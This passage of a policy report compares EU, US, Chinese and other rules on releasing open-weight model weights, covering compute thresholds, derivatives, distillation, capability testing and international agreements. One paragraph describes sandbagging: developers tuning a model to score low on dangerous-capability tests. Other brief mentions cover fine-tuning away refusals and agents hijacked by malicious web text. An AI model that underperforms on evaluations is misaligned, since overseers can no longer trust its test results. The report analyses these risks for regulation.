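Commentators disagree about how much the draft matters. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is showing that it could cut off the flow of open models, but is not doing so. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the authorities had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by July about possible restrictions on foreign access to their most advanced models. Yuyuan Tantian presents the revision as routine and quotes lawyers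 involved in the consultations who thought the ministries had listened to companies' concerns. Its tone is weak evidence, because a state-linked account has good reason to reassure foreign customers. The automatic licence is better evidence, since officials who wanted to stop open releases would be unlikely to offer it.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, anticipated something like this compromise two months before the draft. In a July speech, Xi Jinping had called for encouraging open source but had also demanded "security and controllability". Many observers took the call for open source as a decision in favour of open models, but Webster pointed to the second demand and noted that China's leaders habitually insist on both. An automatic licence gives them both for now, because developers can keep publishing and the ministry gets a procedure that it could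 make stricter without a new law.

China has written stricter rules on publication for certain rare-earth technologies, which it put under export control in October 2025. The notice from the Ministry of Commerce (2025) exempted anything already public but made it punishable to disclose controlled technology to the public without permission. China suspended the notice a month later during a trade truce with the United States. Under a similar clause for AI, uploading a restricted model could be an offence rather than just requiring a filing. This seems unlikely only because the current draft favours open source.

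### Britain, South Korea and Japan

Other countries with capable developers or testers have weaker rules on releases. The UK relies mainly on voluntary testing by AISI, and its export law also exempts technology in the public domain. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks. It can apply to foreign companies whose models affect Korean users, and some of them must appoint a local representative. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with the government and lets it investigate problems and give advice, but not impose fines. None of the three countries has a procedure for approving or refusing an upload like Heron's.

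### Why the different purposes matter

In June 2026 the US government restricted foreigners' access to hosted models, but its export law still did not cover published weights. China's draft rules are nearly the reverse, covering the publication of weights but not access to hosted models. EU law applies to both.

| | EU | United States (federal law) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing Heron's weights | Placing on the market, with systemic-risk duties | Publication, outside export law | Export, with registration now and an automatic licence under the draft, unless prohibited |
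| Offering Heron only as a hosted model | Same duties | Foreign access restricted by order in June 2026, since revoked | Outside export control |
| What officials must learn before the upload | That the model will reach the compute threshold | Nothing | Who is exporting what, to whom, for what use and at what price |
| Power over the published file | Can evaluate it, fine the provider and order withdrawal | None under export law | None under the draft catalogue |

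These differences follow largely from what each government set out to protect. The AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights within the EU, and leaves national security to the member states. The Commission is therefore concerned with what a model can do to people in Europe, and has no reason to treat a download in Iran differently from one in Canada. American export law protects national security and foreign policy, so it matters a great deal who receives a file, and there is little reason to control one that everyone already has.

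China's purposes are more mixed. The spokesperson emphasised that malicious-code technology could reach non-state groups and threaten "common human security", a concern that American or European officials might also raise. But *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes the trade scholar Cui Fan on keeping foreigners from "cherry-picking" Chinese technology. The draft's history supports this second motive. Rong traces it partly to Manus, an AI agent whose makers developed it in China and moved to Singapore in 2025, before Meta agreed to buy the company for at least $2 billion. China prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it had ended the deal. A rule that covers changes of ownership as well as uploads is more clearly suited to preventing another such deal than to preventing a cyberattack.

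This affects what the governments could offer each other. If all three promised to share what they know about a planned open release, the EU could pass on notice that Heron was coming and perhaps the results of safety tests, subject to its confidentiality rules. China could pass on an export registration, which contains no test results. The US government might have nothing to pass on unless the developer had volunteered it. Recognising each other's decisions would be harder still. The Commission would learn nothing about Heron's systemic risk from a Chinese automatic licence, because the ministry grants it for the way the developer transfers the model. Likewise, a good safety evaluation from Brussels would not show a Chinese official whether the model was trained on core data.

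Yuyuan Tantian is more optimistic and suggests that Chinese rules could become a model for other countries. It contrasts American controls that vary by country or alliance, such as the diffusion rule, with Chinese controls based on objective technical measures. It also argues that many governments could check the risks themselves, especially when the weights are open, because testing a model costs far less than training it. AISI's work on Chinese models supports the point about testing. The contrast is less convincing, because China's draft also favors a group of countries by promising easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated.

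Governments often cooperate for different reasons, so their purposes may matter less than this suggests. The United States might want to keep an exploit-writing model from rival armies, the EU might want to protect hospitals, and China might want to protect its own government networks. All three could still prefer that nobody published it. The prohibited entry on malicious code shows that Chinese officials already accept the principle for at least some technology. But each government would have to change something different. China could extend an entry in a catalogue that it revises regularly. The EU could interpret the existing duty to reduce systemic risk as sometimes requiring a developer to keep weights private. The US government would have to make a new exception to its public-domain exclusion and probably defend it in court as a limit on speech.

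## The size and capability at which rules begin to apply

In the example, Heron exceeded every size threshold, but real open-weight models often exceed one country's threshold and not another's. A release may therefore face strict duties in one country and fall outside the rules of another. Most thresholds are amounts of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Legislators would rather know how dangerous a model is, but compute is much easier to write into a law.

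### What the triggers measure

Training compute is an attractive trigger for rules because, among models from around the same time, those trained with more of it are generally more capable. Developers also know the approximate amount before there is a finished model to test.

Parameter count, the number of weights in a model, is a looser sign of capability, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can check it. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most-downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others. They call size an imperfect measure of capability and risk, but think differences this large are still meaningful.

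A leaderboard ranking compares a model with its rivals, while a capability test shows whether it can do a specific task, such as building a working exploit without human help. A model that can build exploits can still do so after better models overtake it and its ranking falls.

Revenue thresholds measure a developer's ability to pay for lawyers and testers. They reasonably spare small companies some paperwork, but they suit open-weight models poorly because published weights are equally dangerous whatever their developer earns, and a company that gives away its best model may earn less than one that sells access.

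### The current numbers

An amount of 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

| Rule | Training compute | Other tests | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Generates text, speech, images or video | Both, as a guide |
| EU, systemic-risk model | Above 10^25 | Designation by the Commission | Either |
| California | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Compute for basic duties, both for the rest |
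| New York, from 2027 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Both for the main duties |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 | Most advanced technology; serious potential effect on life, safety or basic rights | All required |
| China, draft | At least 10^26 | At least 2 trillion parameters; global top ten | Any one |

A model above the EU's 10^25 compute threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The law defines a systemic-risk model as one that rivals the most advanced models in capability or impact, and a developer above the threshold can try to show that its model does not meet that definition. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, after considering factors such as its size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The EU therefore already has a capability trigger, and compute mostly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to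 make its case first.

South Korea also uses revenue and user numbers to decide which foreign companies need a local representative. A company needs one if it has at least 1 trillion won in total revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea.

The US federal government has no training-compute threshold in force. Two earlier federal rules, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the diffusion rule for closed weights, both used 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because a much smaller model could be dangerous in that field.

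China's draft has the most complicated test. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the draft's annex, it restricts a model that meets the compute figure, meets the parameter figure, or "reaches a globally leading level" (达到全球领先水平), which a note in the annex defines as the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. Token Runner is a little-known outlet, but Caixin also reports the 2 trillion figure, and Rong used the same top-ten test when he classified DeepSeek-V4-Pro as restricted. The final numbers could change because the Ministry of Commerce invited comments on the technical indicators as well as the list.

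The ranking test is hard to apply. "Mainstream public evaluations" could mean any of several leaderboards, and these often disagree because one ranks models by users' votes and another by programming tasks. Some list several versions of one model separately, which pushes other companies' models down. A developer whose model ranks tenth could also wait until a rival's release pushes it to eleventh, then export it.

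Ranking in the top ten is also an odd test of danger, because it covers ten models even if all of them are harmless and leaves out the eleventh even if it can write exploits. The test makes more sense as a way to protect a technical lead. In the CCTV News interview, the ministry's spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which fits that purpose better than safety.

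For AI agents, the draft bases its thresholds on design features. Token Runner lists the thresholds as splitting a task into at least 20 steps, running at least 60 agents at once and using at least 200 tools. A developer could easily stay below these by releasing a system limited to 59 agents, and users of an open release could then raise that limit.

### Estimating a model's compute

A simple formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

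training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

The formula counts only active parameters because many large open models are mixtures of experts. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them to process each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any given token. Running K2 requires enough memory for all of its parameters, but it takes only about as much computation as running a model one-thirtieth the size.

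Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the main training run took 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion operations, or about 3 × 10^24. That is enough to make K2 a general-purpose model in the EU, but it is less than a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a small fraction of the thresholds set elsewhere.

Now suppose a developer trains a larger model, Plover, with 2.5 trillion parameters, 60 billion of them active, on 30 trillion tokens. Training would take about 1.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations. The EU would presume that Plover is a systemic-risk model, and China's draft would restrict it because of its parameter count. The rules in California, New York and South Korea would not apply, even if Plover could write exploits as well as Heron. With the same design, the developer would need about 278 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

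| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Above 2 trillion parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No | No |
| Plover | 2.5 trillion | 60 billion | 30 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plover without experts | 2.5 trillion | 2.5 trillion | 30 trillion | 4.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
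| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. Moonshot's K2 came out a year later and was much better at programming, although Moonshot used less than a tenth as much compute to train it. The EU's compute threshold still puts Llama in the higher-risk category and leaves K2 out. A parameter threshold set between the two would have ranked them correctly, but only because K2 is larger, and many small new models are better than large old ones.

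Plover is only 8% above the EU's threshold. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates with a 30% margin of error, so two engineers working in good faith could place it on different sides. The formula also leaves out training done after the main run, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens the approaches that succeeded. Both the EU and California count this later training toward the total.

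Outsiders can check only part of the calculation. They can count an open-weight model's parameters, and its configuration files usually show how many are active, but they cannot tell from the weights how many tokens the developer used in training. Anyone can confirm that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above China's size limit. Whether it crosses the EU's line depends on the number of active parameters and training tokens. If Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens, for example, K3 would cross the line with about 56 billion active parameters.

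### How the rules count derivatives

In the EU, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For K2, that threshold is about 10^24 FLOP. A hospital that fine-tuned K2 on a billion tokens of medical notes would use about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/15,500 of K2's training compute, so it would not become a provider. If the modifier doesn't know the original's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to qualify.

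The one-third rule is sensible if the aim is to spare hospitals the duties of an AI company, but it is nearly useless as a measure of danger. Someone who trained away K2's refusals with ten million tokens of examples would use a hundredth of the hospital's compute and make the model far less safe. The rule also ignores the combined effect of successive modifications. If ten companies in turn each modified a model using a tenth of its original training compute, they would double the total compute, but none would become a provider.

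California's law has a similar effect. Later fine-tuning counts toward a model's total computing operations, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. Someone who adds a little training to a model that already exceeds that threshold therefore has no duties under the law.

China's test is instead based on the number of parameters, which fine-tuning usually doesn't change. A Chinese company's derivative of K3 would still have 2.8 trillion parameters, however little the company had done to it. The draft excludes technology that is already public, but it is unclear whether altered weights would still count as public. The company could also get below the 2 trillion threshold by deleting some of K3's experts, though this would probably make the model somewhat worse.

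### Capability that training compute misses

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Suppose Plover's developer has it write 1 trillion tokens of worked answers, then trains a dense student with 30 billion parameters on those answers and 4 trillion other tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so writing the answers takes about 1.2 × 10^23 operations. Training the student takes another 9 × 10^23. Under the EU's guidelines, the developer has to count both, but the total is only about a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. The student won't match Plover at everything, but it could come close in the skills the answers covered, and it would run on far cheaper machines.

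The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to deal with this by counting a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Plover's student would probably cost $1 million to $2 million at ordinary rental prices, so the bill would not have covered it even if Plover had been large enough to count as a frontier model. To apply such a rule, regulators would also need to know which model was the teacher, and a developer that has copied a rival's model against the rival's terms has a strong reason to hide that.

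Users can also increase a model's capability after training. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and they tend to solve harder problems when they can use more tokens. A user can also run a model many times and keep the best result. GLM-5.3's training compute, for example, does not include the computation that Epoch AI paid for when the model wrote its Firefox exploits. An operator or cloud host can limit how much computation each customer uses for such work, but nobody can limit it for people who run a model on their own machines.

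Better data and model designs have the same effect as distillation, so small new models keep matching large older ones. A fixed compute threshold therefore misses more and more of the models that have any given dangerous ability. It also covers a growing number of models that are no longer remarkable, like Llama 3.1 405B. Legislators could keep changing the threshold, but they would have to lower it to cover the small dangerous models and raise it to exclude the unremarkable large ones.

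### The case for testing capability instead

States could avoid much of this by agreeing to base the threshold on the ability that worries them. For example, a model might be above the threshold if it can take over a certain simulated company network without help in at least two of ten attempts, after testers have trained away its refusals. The same test would work for a dense model, a mixture of experts, a distilled model or a derivative, and it would not need revising when someone found a cheaper way to train. Any government with competent testers could also apply it to published weights without the developer's cooperation.

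AISI and CAISI reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2's hacking ability, which is some evidence that testers in different countries can agree. But the two institutes belong to close allies, and even their results depend on the choice of test, which is why AISI has two estimates of the gap between open and closed models. Governments with opposing interests in the result could argue indefinitely about the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools and the success rate.

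Tests are also slow. A developer can report a compute figure before training ends, but testers need a finished model and then perhaps several weeks. This is less of a problem for open weights than for other models, because the decisive step is the upload, which the developer can postpone, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A delay of several weeks would hurt a company more than Moonshot's shorter one, since rivals release new models constantly, but the company could still sell access in the meantime.

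The most serious problem is that a developer who wants to publish has a reason to make the model score low on the test. It could give the model too few attempts or poor tools, or train it to do badly on tasks that resemble the test. Even honest testers can miss abilities a model has, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. If a developer has deliberately weakened an ability, as Moonshot chose to do with K3.1 Pro's exploit-writing, a low score should count in the model's favour only if an attacker can't restore the ability with a little more training. Testers would therefore have to try to restore it themselves. Developers can misreport compute too, but they can't lower it afterwards by fine-tuning.

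### Which trigger states could share

Compute is the easiest trigger for governments to share because all of these laws already use it. California, New York, South Korea and China's draft use the same threshold, probably because Biden's order made it familiar. Governments would still have to agree on what to count, particularly reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and on a margin of error. None of this requires a developer to reveal much about how it trained its model.

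A threshold of 10^26 is too high for open-weight models. It would miss K2 and Plover, and developers with limited access to advanced chips have strong reasons to keep producing models like them. A shared threshold of 10^25 would cover Plover. California, New York and South Korea would have to lower their thresholds tenfold, and they would then cover many harmless models. That is tolerable if developers only have to report models above the threshold and have them tested. A parameter threshold would be a useful addition, because a government that distrusts a foreign developer's compute figure can count the weights itself once they are public.

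Neither number is a good enough basis for requiring a developer to keep its weights private. States would need a capability threshold for that, and they could start with one field. Hacking is the most promising, since British and American testers already measure it and China's draft would prohibit exports of some malicious-code technology. States would find it harder to share a ranking or a revenue threshold, because every new release changes which models a ranking covers, and each government would want a revenue threshold that suited its own companies.

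A model like K2 would fall below a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP even if it could write exploits. Other states could copy the European Commission's power to designate such a model despite its lower compute, but if nobody had to report the model before release, those states would usually discover its abilities only after its weights were public.

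## What international agreements say about publishing weights

None of the main international agreements on AI requires a state to permit, test or prevent the publication of a model's weights. Those that mention open models mostly encourage them. A government that wants to regulate releases might still find support in one of these agreements, depending on who has accepted it, how firmly it binds them, whether it mentions open weights, and whether it contains a provision that a national release rule could carry out. For example, a state could fulfil a duty to reduce the risks of AI by requiring tests before a model's weights are published.

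| Agreement | Who takes part | Legal force | Open weights | Possible hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States and the EU | Binding after ratification | Not mentioned | Duty to manage risks |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | 38 signatory states | Binding after ratification | "Open-source ecosystem" | Common standards |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Companies | Voluntary | Only protection against theft | Public reports to the OECD |
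| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Voluntary | Only protection before release | Companies' own danger thresholds |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | All UN members | Advice and discussion | A subject for discussion | Shared evidence |
| APEC's Chengdu statement, 2026 | 21 economies | Voluntary | "Open-source models" | "Strong security assurance" |
| US-China dialogue and talks, 2026 | Two governments | Political | No announced commitment | Incident channel |

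### Two treaties

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) points out that countries on other continents can join the Council's conventions. The United States signed the treaty on the first day, along with the UK and the EU.

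Signing the convention does not yet commit a state to its duties. The convention takes effect three months or more after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council, have ratified it. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reported in August 2026 that no signatory had done so. Even if five had ratified it in the first days of September, it would not take effect until January 2027, so it almost certainly binds no one yet.

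The convention would oblige its parties to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have to consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. A state could rely on either duty to justify a rule on publishing weights. But the convention lets each party decide how to deal with private companies, which publish nearly all the leading open models.

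According to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, the convention leaves out national defence, allows exceptions for national security, and does not apply to research on systems not yet available for general use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. The research exception matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A government can still act after a hosted model launches, but it can keep an open-weight model's weights private only before release, and the exception covers that whole period. A party may regulate that period anyway, but the convention does not require it to.

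China has not signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty. It could join only by invitation, after the treaty is in force and with the consent of every party. In the preamble, the signatories favour extending their cooperation to states that share the same values, which makes an invitation hard to imagine.

China has meanwhile founded its own intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create it there on 16 July 2026. They included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). By the end of August there were 38 signatories, still with no Western state among them, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), a review by the German internet registry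 DENIC. The later signatories include Viet Nam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia (Fudan University, 2026).

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved it on 6 November, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that no other founding member had yet done so. At that point, two more ratifications were needed.

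WAICO's agreement covers civilian AI only. Magliveras's article-by-article analysis lists two functions that bear on open weights. Members are to encourage joint efforts towards an open-source ecosystem, and to align their governance rules and technical standards. A shared standard for testing models before their weights are uploaded would fit the second function quite well. If members cannot reach consensus, two thirds of those present and voting can decide, provided that two thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, at least 26 must attend, and if only 26 attend and all vote, 18 votes are enough to pass a decision.

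It is much less clear that such a vote would bind the other members. Magliveras thinks WAICO could issue binding principles without a new treaty, but the functions he lists are to coordinate, promote and share, which is a weak basis for binding governments. An outvoted member could also leave with a year's notice.

WAICO already has one connection to a national release rule. China's draft export rules would make exports to WAICO members easier. China chose membership as a criterion for its own rules and can change it without asking the other members. WAICO has not told China how to regulate its models.

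*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) compares WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to lend money to developing countries. The paper sees access to models as WAICO's main offer. It cites the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that accept the models to accept the accompanying standards and norms "naturally". This is believable for technical standards, because a ministry that builds on Chinese models has good reason to buy compatible tools. It is harder to believe for safety rules, because downloading Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, doesn't give a country any rule about what its own companies may publish.

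### Promises by companies

In its voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, the G7 asks developers of the most advanced AI to test their models before and after release, publish what the models can and cannot do, and protect the weights from theft. The code contains no advice on when to publish weights. Since February 2025, the OECD has collected and published companies' reports on how they follow the code.

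Those reports are the code's most useful feature for rules on releasing weights. Governments could ask every participating developer to explain, before it publishes weights, how it tested whether other people could remove the safeguards through further training. However, only developers that volunteer would answer, and China had no part in writing the code.

The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are more demanding. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* summarises them as a promise by 16 firms to assess risks continuously, set thresholds for acceptable risk and be more transparent. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its threshold. The 16 included Meta, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), but not DeepSeek or Moonshot.

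If companies kept this promise, it would restrict open releases more than hosted ones, because filters and account bans reduce the risk only of a hosted model. The same model could therefore be below the threshold as a hosted service and above it as a download. The commitments do not state this, and they mention weights only when discussing how to secure unreleased ones. Each company also chooses its own threshold, and nobody can penalise it for choosing a high one or for ignoring the one it chose. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was consistent with its promise, but an immediate release might have been too, depending on the threshold Z.ai had chosen.

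### Summits, the UN and the two largest powers

At the same Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU, but not China, said they would work towards shared thresholds for severe AI risks and discuss proposals before the next summit. That summit, held in Paris in February 2025, produced no such thresholds. China signed the closing statement, which called for AI to be open as well as safe, but the United States and the UK refused to. Both China and the United States endorsed the voluntary declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration describes open-source AI as a way to spread the technology's benefits.

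The United Nations has the widest membership. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024) cites a UN finding that only seven states had adopted all the existing texts on AI governance and 118 had adopted none. In August 2025, the General Assembly passed Resolution 79/325, which created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue, both open to the concerns of those 118 states. The resolution includes open AI models among the Dialogue's subjects.

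The panel has 40 members and published its first report on 1 July 2026. The panel, as quoted by DENIC, describes a dilemma for governments. They need evidence to decide well, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". Open weights are probably the clearest case, since nobody can recall them once they are published. The Dialogue met in Geneva a few days later and looked for common ground on testing, risks and standards. Neither body can impose duties on anyone, and the US government rejects the Dialogue. The panel could still help states that want a common account of what open models can do, particularly smaller states without an evaluation institute.

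The United States and China have also begun to talk directly about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese side said AI should stay "always under human control". According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this.

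Neither the Chinese nor the American government has announced any commitment on open weights. The incident channel comes closest to covering them, because the two governments could use it to report a dangerous open release, if they count a release as an incident. Only these two governments take part, but Chinese and American developers make most of the models an agreement would need to cover.

### The Chengdu statement

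One text that both China and the United States accept does mention open models. It is a statement by ministers from the 21 members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), who met in Chengdu on 23 July 2026 under a Chinese chair. The members, which APEC calls "economies" because Hong Kong and Taiwan take part, also include Japan, South Korea, Russia, Canada and Singapore. The ministers note the "important role of trusted open-source approaches" (APEC, 2026). They also urge APEC's members to back open-source models and projects that have "strong security assurance through development and deployment", with due regard for security, data protection and intellectual property.

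An APEC member that ignored the open-source paragraph of the Chengdu statement would not break any obligation. International lawyers look for signs that states meant to bind themselves, such as the word "shall", a ratification procedure or a date of entry into force, and the statement has none of these. The ministers use "encourage" 18 times and acknowledge their members' "different approaches" to AI policy. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reported that the 21 economies had signed the statement. A signature suggests a treaty, but in APEC's own announcement the ministers "issued" the statement.

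The paragraph is also vague because APEC does not define "open-source models". Under the G7's labels, the term would exclude practically all competitive models, since their developers keep the training code private. The ministers presumably meant the loose, everyday sense that includes Kimi K3, because otherwise they would have very little to support.

"Strong security assurance" is also undefined, and "through development and deployment" is hard to apply to open weights. The operator of a hosted model can give assurance about both stages, but the developer of an open-weight model controls only development and leaves deployment to thousands of other people. No open-weight model can meet the requirement if the developer must give assurance for every deployment. If each deployer is instead responsible for its own, the requirement is little help in deciding whether to publish weights.

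### From commitment to domestic law

A provision in an international text changes nothing for a developer until a national official can act on it. A treaty must first be ratified: the government signs it, the legislature approves it, and the government formally notifies the other states of its consent. The duties then fall on the state, and in many countries the legislature must also pass a law before a company has to do anything differently. Often some of that law already exists. The EU, for example, intends to carry out the Council of Europe convention mainly through the AI Act, so ratification would probably add little to the duties of a developer like Heron's. States cannot ratify the Chengdu statement because it contains no obligations.

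Vague terms in international agreements more often become requirements for companies through technical standards. Experts from companies and governments work in a standards body to turn a phrase such as "security assurance" into a list of tests and documents. A regulator then refers to the standard in its rules. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows a standard officially accepted for the purpose is presumed to comply with the matching duty. Legislators therefore don't have to write the technical detail, and the people who write the standard have considerable influence over what the law requires.

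SESEC's *China Hosts 2026 APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards work, describes standards as essential to putting the Chengdu statement into practice. It also reports a Chinese call at the meeting for mutual recognition of standards and joint monitoring of risks. But the statement itself mentions technical standards only once, in a list of subjects on which members may voluntarily share good practice.

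A government can also write a commitment into its contracts or licences. For example, it can refuse to buy services built on open models that lack a specified test report. A purchasing rule like this usually needs no new statute. It also affects foreign models, because a cloud host that wants government customers will ask for the report wherever the developer is based. The rule does not stop anyone from publishing or downloading the weights. A licence condition can stop publication, but only in a state that already requires a licence to publish.

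### One phrase in two countries

Suppose a Chinese company has trained Heron, the model from the earlier example that can write working exploits, and China and the United States both decide to put "strong security assurance" into practice.

China could do it through export licensing. Under the draft catalogue, publishing Heron's weights requires an automatic licence. The Ministry of Commerce could announce that developers must attach a security assessment to their applications, and a standards committee could specify what the assessment must contain. Cheung and Wang describe a similar proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University made in May 2026 at a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court. Under that proposal, basic open-source technology would need only a filing, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls, and core technology would in principle stay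 closed. Heron would be at least in the frontier tier. The ministry could cite the Chengdu statement as evidence that China was doing what the whole region had encouraged.

"Security" would have a broad meaning in such an assessment. As Webster notes, Mandarin generally has one word for both security and safety. China's existing standard for public generative AI services also applies the word to political content, and its list of security risks begins with material that violates "core socialist values". Assessors could therefore check whether Heron leaks sensitive data, writes malicious code, escapes its operator's control or discusses forbidden subjects.

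The United States has no permit that it could attach the phrase to. Cheung and Wang report that Chinese scholars have noticed this and see it as an advantage for the spread of Chinese models. The government could still set conditions as a buyer. CAISI could publish a set of tests, and the White House budget office could tell federal agencies to use only open models that had passed them. Cloud hosts that sell to agencies would then have to get Heron tested or leave it out. This condition would apply only to sales to the government. Setting a condition on release by American developers would require an exception to the public-domain exclusion.

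American cybersecurity specialists use "assurance" to mean evidence that a system resists attack. They would want to know whether Heron's files contain hidden code, whether someone could have tampered with them in transit, and whether malicious text on a web page can hijack an agent built on the model. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models included tests of hijacking. It also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and treated this as a fault. According to Cheung and Wang, the debate in Washington had moved by July 2026 towards banning or labelling open-weight models by country of origin. An official who judged models by their origin could read "assurance" more strictly and decide that no Chinese model offers strong assurance.

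The likely results differ on almost every point:

| Feature of Heron | Chinese assessment | American purchasing test |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids forbidden political subjects | In its favour | Against it |
| Writes exploits after users remove its refusals | Could block the licence | Tolerable in an agency that uses it for defence |
| Files are signed and contain no hidden code | Expected, but not enough | Central |
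| Developer is Chinese | No objection | Possibly disqualifying |

The entry on exploits is perhaps the most surprising. Other states worry most that Heron's weights will help criminals anywhere, but an American purchasing test might hardly cover that risk, because an agency wants to know whether the model is safe for the agency itself. CAISI tests Chinese models for hacking ability, but a buyer does not have to reject a model for being good at hacking. China's assessment could cover the risk of helping criminals if the ministry reads its proposed ban on malicious-code technology broadly.

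Both governments could truthfully say they were following the Chengdu statement. Each could also accuse the other of using it as a pretext, in one case for censorship and in the other for protectionism. A company that wanted to satisfy both might have to publish two versions of Heron, and anyone could then download whichever they preferred.

### Whether vague texts lead to firmer ones

The Chinese news agency Xinhua calls the statement an "action framework" for the coming years in *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026). Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint quoted in The News International, thinks the statement's wording on security assurance helps governments that are hesitant about open models but want to test, verify and use them. In her view, the debate has shifted from open versus closed models to which ecosystem regulators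 and businesses will trust.

There are good precedents for this hope. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no limits on any chemical, but two years later many of the same states agreed to cuts in the Montreal Protocol. In AI, the OECD's non-binding principles of 2019 defined an AI system, and a revised version of that definition is now, with small changes, the legal definition in both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention. The Seoul commitments may be another example, since California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, much as the companies had voluntarily promised to do the year before.

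The opposite view is that vague texts let governments endorse openness without accepting any duty, and that governments are satisfied with this. There are precedents for this too. In 2015, UN members agreed on eleven voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace. DENIC reports that in July 2026 they were still arguing about whether to implement those norms or draft a binding convention. The shared risk thresholds that governments discussed at Seoul disappeared within a year.

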